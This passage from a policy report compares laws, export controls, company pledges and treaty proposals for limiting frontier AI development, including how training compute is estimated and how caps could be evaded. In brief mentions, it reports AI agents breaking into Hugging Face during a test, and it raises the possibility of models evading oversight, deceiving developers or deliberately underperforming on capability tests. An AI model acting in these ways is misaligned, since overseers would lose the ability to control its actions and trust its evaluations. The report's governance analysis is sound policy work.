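The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission had to wait until 2 August 2026 for its powers to enforce them. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93, the European Commission may also ask a developer to do any of the following:

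- comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk";
- restrict the sale of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

Article 93 doesn't mention stopping a training run. The Commission could argue that a pause is a form of mitigation, for instance if its evaluation of a model on sale showed that the next version was likely to be dangerous. The company would answer that the evaluation concerned a different model and that Article 2(8) protects the unreleased one. The company's argument is probably stronger, although no court has ruled on it. The Commission's main leverage is access to the European market. A developer that expects to earn a large share of its revenue there has reason to hesitate before spending billions to train a model it may have to withdraw.

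The Act does provide for stopping development in regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes where companies can try out new systems before selling them. According to the preamble, in the text published by the Council of the EU, if significant risks emerge there and nobody can adequately mitigate them, the result should be "the suspension of the development and testing process". But sandboxes exist largely to give companies legal certainty and quicker access to the market, and a frontier laboratory that dislikes the supervision can stay out.

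The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted and the Commission received in July 2025, contains a more relevant promise. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to proceed with a model's development only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they largely set themselves. Article 55 lets developers rely on such a code to demonstrate that they comply with the law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, so a signatory that ignored its promise would lose this convenient way of showing compliance but could still try another. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

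The EU's newest AI ban also does not cover development. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, prohibits certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It applies to selling such systems, putting them into service or using them for that purpose. According to the preamble, the ban should not prevent companies from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. This is sensible because people use the same capabilities to make medical illustrations and holiday posters, and safeguards added before release can block much of the abuse. But this approach would be a poor model for a danger that arises before release.

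China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures that seven agencies issued in 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They expressly exclude companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public there.

### American reporting laws

The US federal government once required companies to report large training runs while they were still under way. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to demand information from any company developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The company had to tell the government about its training plans, how it protected the model's weights and how the model performed in adversarial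 tests. Anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power. The order did not give the government power to forbid a training run. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalised a more detailed rule on quarterly reports.

California's SB 53 now imposes some similar requirements at state level. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight.

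SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but it defines the term narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it is doubtful that the law required OpenAI to report it.

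SB 53 gives no official the power to license a training run or order it to stop. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company that spends billions on compute. But the law turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. If a company's framework says it will pause training when a model reaches a certain level of danger, and the company continues, the state can sue, though a company can avoid this liability by not making the promise.

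SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have reached further into development. Developers would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut a covered model down completely before they began training it. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but not from training one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing changes with lawmakers that brought it close to California's law. The amended act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

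Illinois has also taken up the subject, in SB 315. But such state legislation can do little about a foreign laboratory with no business or assets in the state.

If a judge ever halts a dangerous experiment, the order will more likely come under general law, in a case like California's suit against OpenAI, than under SB 53. The state would still have to prove unlawful conduct, which would be difficult if the training run had harmed nobody.

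### Export controls

American export controls are the existing rules that most directly limit how much training a developer can do, although they apply to foreign developers. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. The rules also cover many chips made outside the United States, because nearly all advanced chip factories depend on American technology. A Chinese laboratory doesn't need American permission to train a model, but it may be unable to get the hardware for a large training run.

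US export controls on chips restrict AI development in other countries without any agreement between the states involved, and the United States accepts no matching limit on its own laboratories. The controls aim to hold back a rival's capabilities, and they can achieve that while AI progress as a whole continues as fast as before. They can't stop a training run on chips that a laboratory already has, and they encourage the target country to build its own chip industry.

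The controls depend heavily on who is in office. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a framework that would have extended chip licensing to most of the world. It would also have controlled trained models themselves, by requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework, two days before companies had to comply. That December, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which is more powerful than any it could previously sell to China, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. A control that a government can trade for revenue is an unreliable basis for limiting dangerous development.

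A company that can't import chips may still be able to rent them over the internet from a data centre in a third country. In May 2025, the Commerce Department issued guidance warning cloud providers that they might need a licence if they knew that a customer based in China would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover most commercial training. Controls on overseas data centres can limit such training only if they cover tenants as well as owners, because a respectable owner can still rent chips, through an intermediary, to a laboratory that couldn't have bought them.

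### Promises by companies

The clearest commitment to stop development is voluntary. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become intolerable, and committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below them.

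The words "develop or" matter because they cover models that a company does not intend to release. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them. A company under pressure from a competitor can raise a threshold or judge its safeguards more favorably, and the commitments provide for no inspector to challenge that decision and no penalty. The promise can gain some legal force if a company repeats it in the framework it publishes under SB 53. Otherwise, it mainly gives critics, employees and investors a standard to hold the company to.

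The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is more recent, and weaker on this point. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), describes provisions on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could reach development, since an auditor might examine a company's test environments before it releases anything. But the Accord sets out what companies "should" do, and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". It may still be useful if auditors get real access and publish what they find, because the summer's break-ins involved failures inside companies that outsiders could not see.

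Governments have not made a comparable promise to each other. The statements that the United States and China issued in September 2026 set up talks on AI but did not limit training.

| Instrument | Stage it reaches | Binding? | Power to halt development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Systems made available for use, and earlier testing that could interfere with rights | On states that ratify, once in force | No. The clause on moratoriums covers only "certain uses" |
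| EU AI Act, general rules | Sale, putting into service, use and real-world testing | Yes | Only inside regulatory sandboxes |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | From the large pre-training run, for models bound for the EU market | Yes | None stated. The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| EU code of practice | Development, release and use | No, but signatories can use it to show compliance | The company decides |
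| China's Interim Measures | Services offered to the public | Yes | No |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training runs and large clusters | Revoked in January 2025 | No. It required reports |
| California's SB 53 | Training, internal use and release | Yes | No. The state can seek penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports and release | From 1 January 2027 | No. The state can seek penalties |
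| US export controls | Supply of chips for training and inference abroad | Yes, on exporters | Can deny chips, but can't stop a run on chips already in place |
| Seoul commitments | Development and deployment | No | The company decides |
| White House Accord | Companies' internal controls and audits | No | No |

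## Can computing power serve as the measure of what is restricted?

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and President Biden's revoked order all use training compute to determine which models or developers they cover, but none limits how much compute a developer may use. A treaty could use the same measure to set a cap. Compute would then have to separate dangerous models from harmless ones more accurately, because a cap that covers a harmless model stops useful work, while a reporting rule that does so only creates unnecessary paperwork. A cap would also fail in its purpose if it allowed a dangerous model to be trained.

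### Why regulators count operations

Anyone worried about dangerous abilities would rather restrict those abilities directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), acknowledges that this would be preferable. But nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. A developer does know roughly how much compute the training will use, because it has to plan such an expensive run in advance (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

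Compute is also somewhat related to danger. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text. Better prediction tends to bring more abilities, and more abilities tend to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler stress that each of these relationships is imperfect, which makes compute "a very crude proxy for risk". But developers can't easily cheat on this measure. A developer that cuts its compute and changes nothing else gets a weaker model, whereas one that wants a low score on a test of dangerous abilities can train its model to do badly on the test.

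Compute is also attractive as a measure because it needs physical chips, which few companies can make. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the lithography machines needed to print those processors, and two or three firms dominate the specialised memory. For now, governments can start counting chips at these few companies, but China is building its own supply chain, so the concentration may not last. A cloud company can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data, which matters to laboratories that want to keep their work secret.

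### Two ways to do the sum

Engineers estimate the compute for a training run with a short formula:

C = 6ND

The computation needed to train a model can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model, mostly its weights), and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations.

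Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens). This run would be illegal under the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, but it would fall below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk.

Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and N in the formula should count only that fraction. A model with 600 billion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time needs about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. Someone who counted all 600 billion would get 5.4 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put the model well over the EU's threshold. The formula also covers only one pass through the data in one run, so a regulator has to add later training separately.

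An inspector who doesn't trust the developer's figures can estimate the computation used from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the time they ran and their utilisation. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice, which is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Sixteen of them at 40% utilisation perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues get two years because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast.

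An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to that of one H100 chip, so a chip that works twice as fast counts as two. The unit lets a rule cover chips from different makers, including chips not yet designed. It leaves out memory and the speed of the connections between chips, which also affect training, though Scher and colleagues think they matter less than raw computing speed.

The MIRI draft would let no one keep a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few hobbyists. Its purpose is to make the training cap enforceable. Without it, a company could exceed the cap in a private data centre that nobody was watching. The cap is still needed because a laboratory could otherwise train whatever it liked at a monitored site. If both apply, inspectors can watch the large sites for forbidden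 runs and mostly ignore the small ones, which are too slow to matter. An evader would need about 320 H100s, twenty times the permitted number, to finish 10²⁴ FLOP in three months at 40% utilisation.

### How long would a fixed cap last?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can do what takes 10²⁴ × *gᵗ* FLOP today. Bengio and colleagues think the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, so 5 × 10²⁶ is a reasonable stand-in for the frontier. That is 500 times the cap of 10²⁴. A run at the cap would match today's frontier in about 5.7 years if *g* is 3, and in about 3.5 years if *g* is 6.

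The cluster limit becomes less effective at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall below one to give the same assurance after three years of threefold annual gains. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, also from MIRI, thinks governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

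Much depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, and nobody knows that rate well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the more careful estimates. It combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability, then compares models within three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in a family share a training recipe but differ in size, so the comparison shows how much extra compute raises capability when the methods stay the same. Capability is *k* ln *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute, *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. On average, *k* was 0.168. Among frontier models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

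This estimate is sensitive to *k*, which comes from just twelve models. The Llama 2 family gives a 4-fold yearly gain, while the Llama 3.1 family gives a 20-fold gain, a figure Ho and colleagues distrust. With statistical uncertainty included, the yearly gain could be anywhere from none to 50-fold.

A blog post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), gets higher figures by fitting a trend line to the models that were the most efficient of their time. This is arguably the right thing to measure for a cap, because the concern there is how little compute a latecomer needs to match an ability that somebody has already demonstrated. But newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests. If some of them also learned from the outputs of stronger models, part of their apparent efficiency comes from the compute another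 laboratory used to train those stronger models.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP matches 5 × 10²⁶ today |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier study of models from 2012 to 2023, cited by the MIRI Technical Governance Team | About 3 times | 5.7 years |
| Bengio and colleagues, from a 2024 study | 2 to 6 times | 9 to 3.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6 times | 3.5 years |
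| Ho and colleagues, full range | 1 to 50 times | Never to 1.6 years |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team, models from 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2.2 to 1.5 years |

The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed this literature in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. It concluded that the yearly gain is probably severalfold and possibly tenfold or more, but that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. It also suspects that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, a treaty that restricted research on algorithms but ignored data would leave much of the gain unrestricted.

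A cap might last longer than the table implies. These estimates all come from years in which developers were also using several times more compute each year, and the algorithmic gains may have depended partly on that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Epoch AI likewise puts the transformer's benefit at 10 to 50 times, but only at large scale. Developers limited to 10²⁴ FLOP might therefore find fewer improvements, or benefit less from the ones they find.

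A cap on training compute becomes less effective when better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a capable model. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer alone cut this requirement to about a seventh, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress, and that another such jump could come with little warning. Much of the work behind such discoveries consists of runs far smaller than the final one. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, press reports suggest that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. A cap on each run would leave many such experiments legal. This is why the MIRI draft also restricts research, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

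### When a smaller run makes a better model

Since late 2024, training compute has become a less reliable guide to which models are more capable at any given moment, which makes falling costs harder to manage. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

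Changes in post-training explain this. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it. Then they learned to use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through a problem at length, which improved performance greatly for the compute it used. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods could cut pre-training compute tenfold with no loss of performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and still $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments, and it was under pressure from competitors.

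Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 weakens the case for compute thresholds less than it seems to. Epoch expected developers to exhaust the gains that take little compute within about a year and return to larger runs, and it predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5. Its comparison also covers only the final training run. Counting experiments, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. Still, a cap also has to hold until developers return to larger runs, and a tenfold saving in compute is as large as the gap between the EU's threshold and the higher one in Biden's order.

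After this episode, counting compute beyond pre-training looks like the better choice, even though it is more work. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, partly because later training usually added around 1% more compute. The EU's law also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and SB 53 includes later fine-tuning.

A measure of training compute leaves out inference, the compute used when the model runs. A user can get better results from the same weights by having the model reason for longer, or by producing a hundred answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of performance, since developers can trade one kind of compute for the other. It is hard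 to see how a regulator would do this in advance, because the amount of inference depends on what each user later decides to do. Barnett points out that if making a model dangerous takes an enormous amount of inference, only large clusters could supply it, and a treaty would already monitor those. Domestic laws that don't monitor clusters lack this safeguard.

Developers can also benefit from compute that others have already used. *Beyond Training* lists several ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold, taken from work by Pistillo and Villalobos, such as fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, or enlarging one. Distillation is another, because the student's training total doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. Since distillation needs a stronger teacher, it is mainly a problem for a cap set below models that already exist, as in the MIRI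 draft. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with public weights, so they add a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of old models.

Distributed training could get around the limit on cluster size. If the work can be split, the 320 H100s that could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months could be spread across twenty offices with sixteen chips each. This is awkward for ordinary pre-training, because the chips must constantly exchange updates. Reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes, so the shift towards it makes dispersal easier. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size limit further, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. The last two would bring inspectors much closer to ordinary computer owners.

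### What else could a rule count?

Capability tests measure what people fear more directly than computing power does. If a model can find unknown flaws in banking software, it hardly matters how many operations went into training it. But tests come too late for a rule meant to prevent the training of such a model, because a model must be at least partly trained before anyone can test it. Heim and Koessler add that testers can rarely prove that an ability is absent, that small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and that a company or the model itself might deliberately underperform. Two rival states would also have to agree on the tests and give each other's inspectors access to their best models. Tests seem best suited to deciding what should happen to an existing model, including whether its developer may continue training it.

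One compromise is to use effective compute, which adjusts compute for progress in methods. If a developer's methods are four times as efficient as those behind some reference model, each operation counts as four. This would solve the problem of decay if anyone could measure effective compute. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it because there is no agreed measure of performance, and because publishing the figures could reveal how far a company's algorithms had advanced. Ho and colleagues also report a range of 1 to 50, which makes the conversion factor too uncertain for a court to use in deciding whether a company broke the law.

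Money is easier to audit than computing power. Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies that spend $1 billion a year on AI research, and SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. A spending test includes the experiments that a limit on single runs misses, and it still applies if a company trains a smaller model. It works well for deciding who must appoint a risk officer or report incidents, but poorly as a limit on development. A revenue test misses a laboratory that sells nothing, and either test could miss a government programme with a secret budget. Efficiency gains weaken a spending limit as they do a compute cap, and falling chip prices weaken it further. A company over the threshold may also be doing nothing dangerous, so regulators would still need another measure to decide which of its projects had to stop.

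An advantage of counting chips is that an inspector can do it before anyone decides how to use them, and without asking about algorithms. But the count measures what the owner could do rather than actual use, so a strict limit would block a good deal of harmless use, and a generous one would leave room for forbidden training. The count also leaves out how long the chips run, although a small cluster can do as much work in five years as a large one does in a month.

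Regulators could count a model's users, which is one of the EU's criteria. Doing so makes sense for harms that grow with a model's popularity, but it misses every model that a developer keeps for its own research.

### A filter and a limit are different things

Heim and Koessler argue that compute should serve only as an initial filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Tests and risk assessments then determine what the developer has to do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position, and treats thresholds for compute, capability and risk as tools with different purposes. Critics of compute thresholds often conclude that governments should drop them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler reply that she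 overlooks what the thresholds are for.

Other areas of law also use numerical thresholds as rough proxies for risk. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a platform doesn't suddenly become dangerous at that number. The AI Act lets a developer argue that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate a model below that level as posing one, so mistakes in either direction are fairly easy to correct.

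The defenders also point out that a threshold can move. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. But it isn't obvious which way to move it. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler could find no model officially reported above 10²⁶ FLOP, and less than two years later the largest runs had probably passed that level. As training runs grow, more models cross a fixed threshold, including some that experience has shown to be harmless, which is a reason to raise it. But efficiency gains also allow capable models to stay below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. A regulator that only wants reports can tolerate this conflict, because it can set the threshold low and ask little of developers just above it.

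Heim and Koessler suggest as a general principle that crude measures should trigger mild duties, and that stricter duties call for higher thresholds. A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP does the opposite by applying the most severe rule possible, based on a crude measure, at a level that many existing models exceed. Its supporters argue coherently that nobody knows where the danger begins and that guessing too high could be fatal. How persuasive this is depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten may accept many pointless prohibitions to avoid it, while someone who thinks it negligible will see no benefit that justifies them.

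Even a government that accepts the argument will find it harder to lower the cap than to write it. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the computing for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million, so 10²⁴ costs about $700,000. If efficiency triples every year and a cap of 10²⁴ falls to match, it will be about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP after four years. A run of that size costs less than $9,000, even if chips get no cheaper. The rule would then cover university departments and small businesses, and inspectors would have to watch far more than a handful of companies. Being able to lower the threshold gives governments more time, but how much depends on whether they can also slow the research that makes lowering it necessary.

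## How would licensing of AI development work across borders?

A compute threshold only determines which projects a rule covers. The rule could then require a licence, meaning that a developer needs an authority's approval to start or continue a project. Licensing is stricter than the reporting duties in Europe and California, but unlike a halt, it allows work above the threshold if the developer can satisfy the authority that the risk is acceptable. If licensing is purely national, a developer who fails to get a licence can still train the model in another country.

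### What a developer would have to show

A developer that must register, report or be audited can still proceed unless some other rule forbids it. It registers by telling the authority who it is and perhaps where its chips are. It reports by describing its plans, test results or accidents, and an auditor checks whether its account is true and whether it follows the required procedures. A developer that needs a licence has to wait for approval before it proceeds, so the authority can do harm by being slow.

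A licensing authority could require approval at several points. Before training, it can examine the planned compute, the data, the company's security and its past conduct, but it has no model to test. Before internal deployment, it can test the model, and a refusal would still keep the model away from the company's code and experiments. The authority would have the most evidence just before release, but by then the company may have spent months using the model to build the next one. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) offers American templates such as staged approval of medicines, certification of aircraft designs and accident-prevention requirements for nuclear plants. A training licence would also need conditions on testing, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

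One idea under discussion in the United States is to check models before they help build their successors. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, finds this more practical than a ban on self-improving AI, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. A regulator would also find it hard to sustain a decision to reject a finished model, because the developer couldn't earn back money it had already promised to spend. An opinion article in Common Dreams, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, cites reports that Anthropic, for example, has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable.

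In 2026 the United States began doing something like licensing models at release, though it had passed no licensing law. In June President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models. The Cato Institute (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims being a licensing regime. Dean Ball writes in *What Should Be Done* that the administration then revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, because of security fears. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two leading American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days that month because of the government. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, cites a report that the administration cleared a broad launch in July.

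Ball complains that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Foreign users also lost access because of a decision their own governments had no part in. Internationally agreed criteria could help with both problems, but a development licence would have to cover training as well as release.

### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would judge governments and leave governments to judge companies. The plan has four steps:

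1. The IAIO writes minimum standards together with national regulators.
2. Each state puts the standards into its own law and licenses its own developers.
3. The IAIO examines the state's laws and its ability to enforce them, then grants or refuses certification.
4. Certified states refuse to import products whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to those states.

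Developing an AI model might require three kinds of licence. The company would need one, based on its security, its policy on sharing models and its record of obeying the rules. Each large project, perhaps any using more than 10²⁴ FLOP, would need another. The company would have to describe the training method, data and hardware in advance, and either it or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. A data centre with more than, say, 1,000 suitable chips would need the third, and its operator could not serve unlicensed companies or projects.

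Under these sample numbers, a data centre just below the limit could host a training run that needs a licence, since a thousand H100s at 40% utilisation can complete 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. The developer would be breaking the law, but the data centre would have no licensed operator to report it. Trager and colleagues suggest defining data centres by total computing speed, and taking into account how close together the chips are, to catch developers who split up their training.

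The scheme borrows from aviation, shipping and finance. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO can't ground airlines, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that country falls short of ICAO standards, and China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet those standards. The International Maritime Organization also audits states, and foreign ports may detain or turn away the ships of a state that fails. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, checks whether a country's authorities apply its rules in practice, and puts countries with weak controls on a grey or black list.

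Trager and colleagues cite encouraging figures for two of these bodies. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. These figures are weak evidence that the institutions themselves were effective, because aircraft also became much better over those 75 years, and Trager and colleagues accept that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. The figures do show that governments will let an international body assess them when a poor assessment would lose them business.

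Certifying the state has an advantage over checking each product at the border because it can also discourage unlicensed development of models that are never exported. Border checks cannot catch a laboratory that keeps its best model for its own research. But if its government lost certification for tolerating an unlicensed project, every AI exporter in the country would suffer, so those exporters would have a reason to demand enforcement. The EU's AI Act has no comparable means of influencing the development of a model that stays in its home country.

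Trade restrictions would be harder to apply to AI than to aviation. An aircraft has to land somewhere, but a car designed with the help of an unlicensed model looks like any other car. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export-control frameworks would have to evolve. They think the restrictions could comply with world trade law because it allows exceptions for safety and national security. A trade panel might still ask how much a ban contributed to safety and whether a less restrictive measure was available. Trager and colleagues expect the restrictions to pass if they are effective, but effectiveness is harder to show when importers can't tell which goods are affected.

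The IAIO could also require every certified state to write the trade restrictions into its own law. States would normally prefer to let others punish an offender, but under this rule punishment would be automatic, and anyone who wanted to spare the offender would have to get the law changed. Such an agreement would be harder to start, however, and could unravel if a large market left.

If national regulators carry out inspections, an American laboratory need not show its methods to foreign officials. But the IAIO might still need to know about the latest gains in algorithmic efficiency to set a sensible compute threshold. Trager and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which persuaded states to share intelligence by restricting it to a few staff and punishing leaks, but they doubt that similar measures would fully protect sensitive information about AI. The IAIO could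 inspect companies directly in poorer states that request it, which would spare those states the cost of a specialised agency.

The plan covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues leave out systems built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes such as defence, because they expect arms control to take longer. A government could therefore keep its certification while training a more dangerous model in a military programme.

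### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, would cover military and public projects as well as private ones. Their Conditional AI Safety Treaty gives the central role to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. The institutes would set and revise a compute threshold, and could add other measures to it. Above the threshold a developer would face three audits:

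- The institutes or other public bodies would test the model at intervals during its development, with some access to its inner workings.
- Accredited private auditors could check whether the company protects its models and other secrets from theft.
- Such auditors could also examine how the company manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously.

If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or misuse, the state would have to make sure that work on the model paused. The institutes could also demand a safety case, a structured argument that the developer has kept the risk below a set level. American nuclear regulators, for example, set a goal of fewer than one core-damage accident per reactor in 10,000 years. Scholefield and colleagues don't propose an equivalent number for AI or say what would end a pause.

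The treaty is also ambiguous about what happens when a test is inconclusive, which is the most likely result. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to "be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the duty to pause applies when the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. Britain's institute has said that its tests can't certify a model as safe. On a strict reading, the treaty might therefore stop almost all development above the threshold, while on a lenient one it would amount to compulsory audits with a rarely used power to pause development.

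The earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review contain the same disagreement. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will need proof of danger, and suggests tests that would persuade them, such as a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts to make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil instead want developers to provide evidence of safety. Ideally, they would like developers to explain how their systems reach conclusions, but they accept that this isn't yet possible and would settle for broader risk assessments.

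Most of the proposals would use training compute to decide which models need attention, and would revise the threshold as algorithms improve. Many also include rules on the developer's security. The proposed thresholds differ widely. The table compares Miotti and Wasil's figure with those of Trager and colleagues, the campaigner Tolga Bilge and the campaign group PauseAI. The costs are based on Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices.

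| Proposal | Regulation begins at | Approximate cost of the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ FLOP | $700 |
| Bilge | 10²³ FLOP | $70,000 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | $700,000 |
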